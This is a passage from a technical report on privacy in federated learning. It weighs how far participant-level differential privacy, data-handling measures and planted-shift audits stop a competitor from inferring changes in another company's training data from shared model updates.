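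The loss of accuracy can be much larger. On Texas100, a set of hospital records with 100 classes, Kuehne-Schlinkert trained a single model without a federation. It was 53% accurate without noise, 42% at $\varepsilon=8$ and 21% at $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=1$, an attack on individual records performed close to guessing, but multiplying that $\varepsilon$ by B's 240 changes gives 240, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

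Noise may also hinder an attacker less if it wants the share of each label rather than individual records. *Whispers of Data* reports that privacy noise hardly affects its attack on a participant's label distribution, because the attacker also trains its simulated participants with various amounts of noise. A could do the same.

### Noise that hides a whole participant

B needs a guarantee that covers its entire dataset, which participant-level differential privacy provides. Each participant shortens its whole update to a length of at most $S$. The server adds up the updates, adds random noise with standard deviation $zS$ to every weight, and divides by the number of participants. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) points out that, unlike with DP-SGD, the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of local training steps,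 because each participant releases one update per round.

This limits any test A could run. B's update can move by at most $2S$, however much its data change, so A sees a shift of at most $2/z$ standard deviations in one round, or $2\sqrt{T}/z$ if it combines $T$ rounds.

The trouble is the effect on training. With $N$ participants and $d$ weights, the noise in the average has a length of about $zS\sqrt{d}/N$, while the average update is no longer than $S$. For $z=1$, the noise is longer than the longest possible update by these factors:

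| Weights in training | 5 participants | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (the digit network) | 219 | 37 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 3,600 (the census network) | 12 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 1,290 (only the digit network's last layer) | 7 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

And $z=1$ isn't much noise. If everyone takes part in all 20 rounds, standard accounting gives

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{T}{2z^2}+\frac{\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{z},$$

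which is about 31 for $\delta=0.00001$. Bringing $\varepsilon$ down to 1 takes a $z$ of about 22. Phone federations can manage with less noise because each phone takes part in few rounds, but companies normally join every round.

The experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. Melis and colleagues tried participant-level privacy on a model that recognises gender from photographs. With up to 30 participants, the training never converged, and they concluded that the method needs thousands. In *Fed-IGTD*, Chushig-Muzo, Milara and colleagues (2026) used five participants and five datasets, from healthcare to radar. Participant-level privacy made the models substantially worse even at moderate settings. They also tested the steps separately and found that the noise caused most of the loss in performance, with less from shortening the updates and weighting participants equally.

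Kuehne-Schlinkert saw training diverge with five participants on a task much like B's, classifying manufacturing defects from 14 measurements. But that network had 26 million weights for fewer than 2,000 records, so the failure is weak evidence about networks of a sensible size.

Rangwala and colleagues add noise to hide the share of a sensitive class in an organisation's data, such as a lender's default rate, in federations where regional servers combine the updates before passing them on. They add less noise for organisations in large regions, where the neighbours' updates already partly hide each one, than for an organisation that is alone in its region. Compared with giving everyone the same noise, this raised accuracy by up to 14.84 percentage points on images and 12.16 on text, at $\varepsilon=0.99$. There is no accuracy gain when all regions are equally exposed, so a handful of companies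 that report to a single server would not benefit, because they form only one region.

Training fewer weights also reduces the noise, as the table shows, so the companies could train only the last layer of an existing network. Even then, with five companies and $z=1$, the noise would be 7 times as long as the longest possible update.

A federation could add less noise than a formal guarantee requires. Suppose a subtle shift in B's data moves its update by only a tenth of $S$. With $z=0.1$, that change equals one standard deviation of the noise in each round, so A needs at least nine rounds to reach three standard deviations. In the last-layer example with five companies, the noise falls to 0.7 times the longest update, and training might still work at that level. The formal $\varepsilon$ would exceed 1,000, so only a test could show whether this much noise protects B.

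The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it, A can't remove any of it. With secure aggregation, each participant can add a share instead, so that the shares sum to the required noise and no one has to trust the server to add it. But A can subtract its own share, which leaves 89% of the noise in a federation of five and 71% in a federation of two. Participants should therefore calculate their shares as if there were one participant fewer.

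Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can weaken some attacks and strengthen others, so it is no substitute for calibrated noise. At a rate of 50%, it lowered the score of Fu and colleagues' attack on the language model from 91% to 58%. But when Melis and colleagues inferred where the writers of another participant's texts came from, their attack's score rose from 0.93 without dropout to 0.99 with 70% dropout. Dropout makes a model memorise less, which hinders attacks on single records, but it may also make the model learn more informative features. A's attack depends on such broad features, so dropout could well help A.

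### Changing how the federation runs

An operator can also change the data, the schedule or the access instead of adding noise to the models. The case for most of these measures is inferred from how FedAvg works.

| Measure | Effect on A | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back a new product's data until launch | Nothing about it reaches the model early | The model can't help with the product's first defects | Inferred |
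| Keep label shares constant in training | Hides a change in the defect rate, but not in process conditions | Predictions need correcting | Inferred |
| Phase new data in | Smaller steps, same total | The model adapts later | Inferred |
| Renew everyone's data on the same date | Harder to tell whose data changed | Coordination | Inferred |
| Fix all data for a whole run | No shifts between rounds | The model goes out of date | Inferred |
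| Hold fewer, longer rounds | Less precise dates | Local copies drift further apart | Inferred |
| Withhold participant counts and weights | Little, since A can estimate its own weight | Participants can't check the averaging | Inferred |
| Add participants | Dilutes B's change, but slowly | Suitable partners are scarce | Tested with up to ten |
| Give predictions instead of weights | No weights, gradients or subtraction | Ordinary FedAvg becomes impossible | Tested on records, not on shifts |

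B's most reliable protection is to hold back new data, because data it doesn't train on can't affect the model. B knows its own launch dates, so it can start holding data back without waiting for a jump in its validation loss. It should keep training on old data rather than skip the round, because its absence would itself change the average.

Manufacturers may already keep label shares constant because defects are rare, and raw production data contains few examples of them to train on. In the defect data that Kuehne-Schlinkert used, each participant had at most 200 sound parts and repeated its defective ones until the two classes were roughly balanced. If B always trains on equal numbers of sound and defective parts, a rise in its defect rate from 2% to 4% doesn't change the label shares in its training data.

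The model then overestimates the risk, but B can correct this on its own computers. If the true defect rate is 2%, B multiplies the predicted odds by 0.02/0.98, which turns a prediction of 50% into 2% and one of 90% into about 16%. The correction uses B's current defect rate, which never has to leave the site. B's process conditions could still reveal the new component.

Adding participants doesn't hide an input that only B uses, such as a new raw material. The companies could instead merge materials into broad categories. Melis and colleagues tested something similar by restricting a text model to common words. Cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered the precision of an attack on individual records from 0.94 to 0.82, but it also lowered the model's own score from 0.91 to 0.84.

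### Phasing in a change

Suppose A watches the bias for the "defective" class, which varies around a steady level with a standard deviation of 1 in arbitrary units. Switching to B's new data raises that level by 5 if B does it in one round, or by about 1 per round if B replaces a fifth of the old data in each of five rounds.

The difference between two successive rounds has a standard deviation of 1.4. The single jump is therefore 3.5 standard deviations, and each small step is only 0.7. An attacker who looks for spikes will probably miss all five steps. The slow rise will also look like a model gradually settling early in training.

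But the total change is still 5. CUSUM, with the settings used earlier, adds up departures from the old level and raises an alarm above 5:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level after a single switch | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CUSUM | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| Level when B phases the data in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| CUSUM | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 |

If we ignore random variation, phasing in the change delays the alarm from the second round to the fourth. A could also wait and compare the average of the five rounds before the change with the average of five rounds after it. The difference is 7.9 standard deviations, whether or not B phased in the change.

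Phasing in the change over a few rounds therefore hides its date better than it hides the change itself. Phasing it in over 50 rounds would hide the change better, because A could mistake the slow rise for the ordinary trend of training. But the shared model would then take 50 rounds to catch up with B's production.

### Dates, releases and predictions

If all participants renew their data in the same round, the others' ordinary swaps help to hide B's shift. In a federation of five where swaps cause most of the variation, this halves the ratio of effect to noise compared with a round in which only B swaps. It does not help if A and B are the only participants. A also knows which rounds to test when the swaps share a schedule. With ten swap dates in 100 rounds, A can lower the detection threshold from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.8 and still keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

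Fixing the data for a whole run, as the OpenFold3 partners did, avoids this. A can still compare the final models of two runs, but if the federation trains once a year, A learns only that something changed during the year.

Fewer, longer rounds are less effective. They can hide a record that enters and leaves the training between two releases, but a lasting shift will still be present at the next release. Longer local training may also increase the shift's effect.

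Giving A predictions instead of weights would withhold much more information from it. A couldn't subtract its own contribution, compute approximate gradients or look inside the network. But participants in FedAvg need the weights to train. Training could perhaps run inside a sealed part of the processor that A can't read, similar to the hardware that Elkordy and colleagues mention for servers.

Even then, A could run its own records through each new version and watch the average predicted chance of a defect. Fu and colleagues dated many records using only predictions. When they hid the probabilities and released only the predicted label, the score fell by just 3 points on the language model and 2 on the image classifier.

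### An audit with planted shifts

B can estimate its own exposure without anyone's help. It has the model from the start of a past round, $\theta_{r-1}$, its upload $b_r$ and the resulting average $\theta_r$. It trains again from $\theta_{r-1}$ on a batch with a planted shift and gets a different copy, $b_r'$. If $p_B$ is B's share of the data, the global model would have been

$$\theta_r'=\theta_r+p_B\,(b_r'-b_r).$$

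In the earlier example with three equal participants, the global value was 0.62, and B might have uploaded 0.62 as well. If the planted shift raises B's upload to 0.68, the global value becomes 0.64, and the average that A extracts for the other two participants rises from 0.68 to 0.71. B can compare this change with the ordinary variation in the models it has saved, and with the effect of a fresh batch without a shift. The formula is exact only for plain FedAvg, and only in the first affected round.

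A full audit replays several rounds with all participants:

1. The auditor picks one participant as the attacker and uses only that participant's information set. The participants have to receive the replayed models to train on them, so they should use old data whose changes are no longer secret.
2. Before the replay, the auditor chooses the metric and sets the threshold on separate quiet runs.
3. Another participant plants realistic shifts of several sizes, such as defect rates of 2.5%, 3% and 4%, or the records from a past product launch.
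4. For each shifted run, there is a control run in which the same participant swaps in fresh records without a shift. Further controls include a missed round and a change in the learning rate.
5. The person running the detector doesn't know which runs contain a shift, or when it happens.
6. The auditor reports the share of shifts detected, the share of control runs with a false alarm, and the error in the estimated date.

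Melis and colleagues used eight control runs in their test of averaged models, which is too few for an audit. Even if none of the eight produces a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With 100 control runs and no false alarms, that upper limit falls to 3%.

The detection rate should be measured at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, because an overall score can make an attack look harmless even if the attacker is nearly always right in the few cases where it is confident. *United We Defend* (2026), which tests defences for individual records in federations of ten, reports both measures.

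A competitor could use the same two rates to judge how far to trust an alarm. Suppose the detector finds 80% of shifts and gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary swaps, and one swap in 20 contains a shift. Among 100 swaps, it would raise about four correct alarms and five false ones. A competitor who had also read in the trade press that a launch was expected that month could trust the alarm more.

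To test a protection, the auditor repeats the replay with the protection switched on and also records the shared model's accuracy. The attacker must be free to adapt, for instance by adding the same noise to its simulations or by comparing longer periods when other participants phase in their data. Otherwise the audit may only show that the protection defeats a detector built for an unprotected federation.
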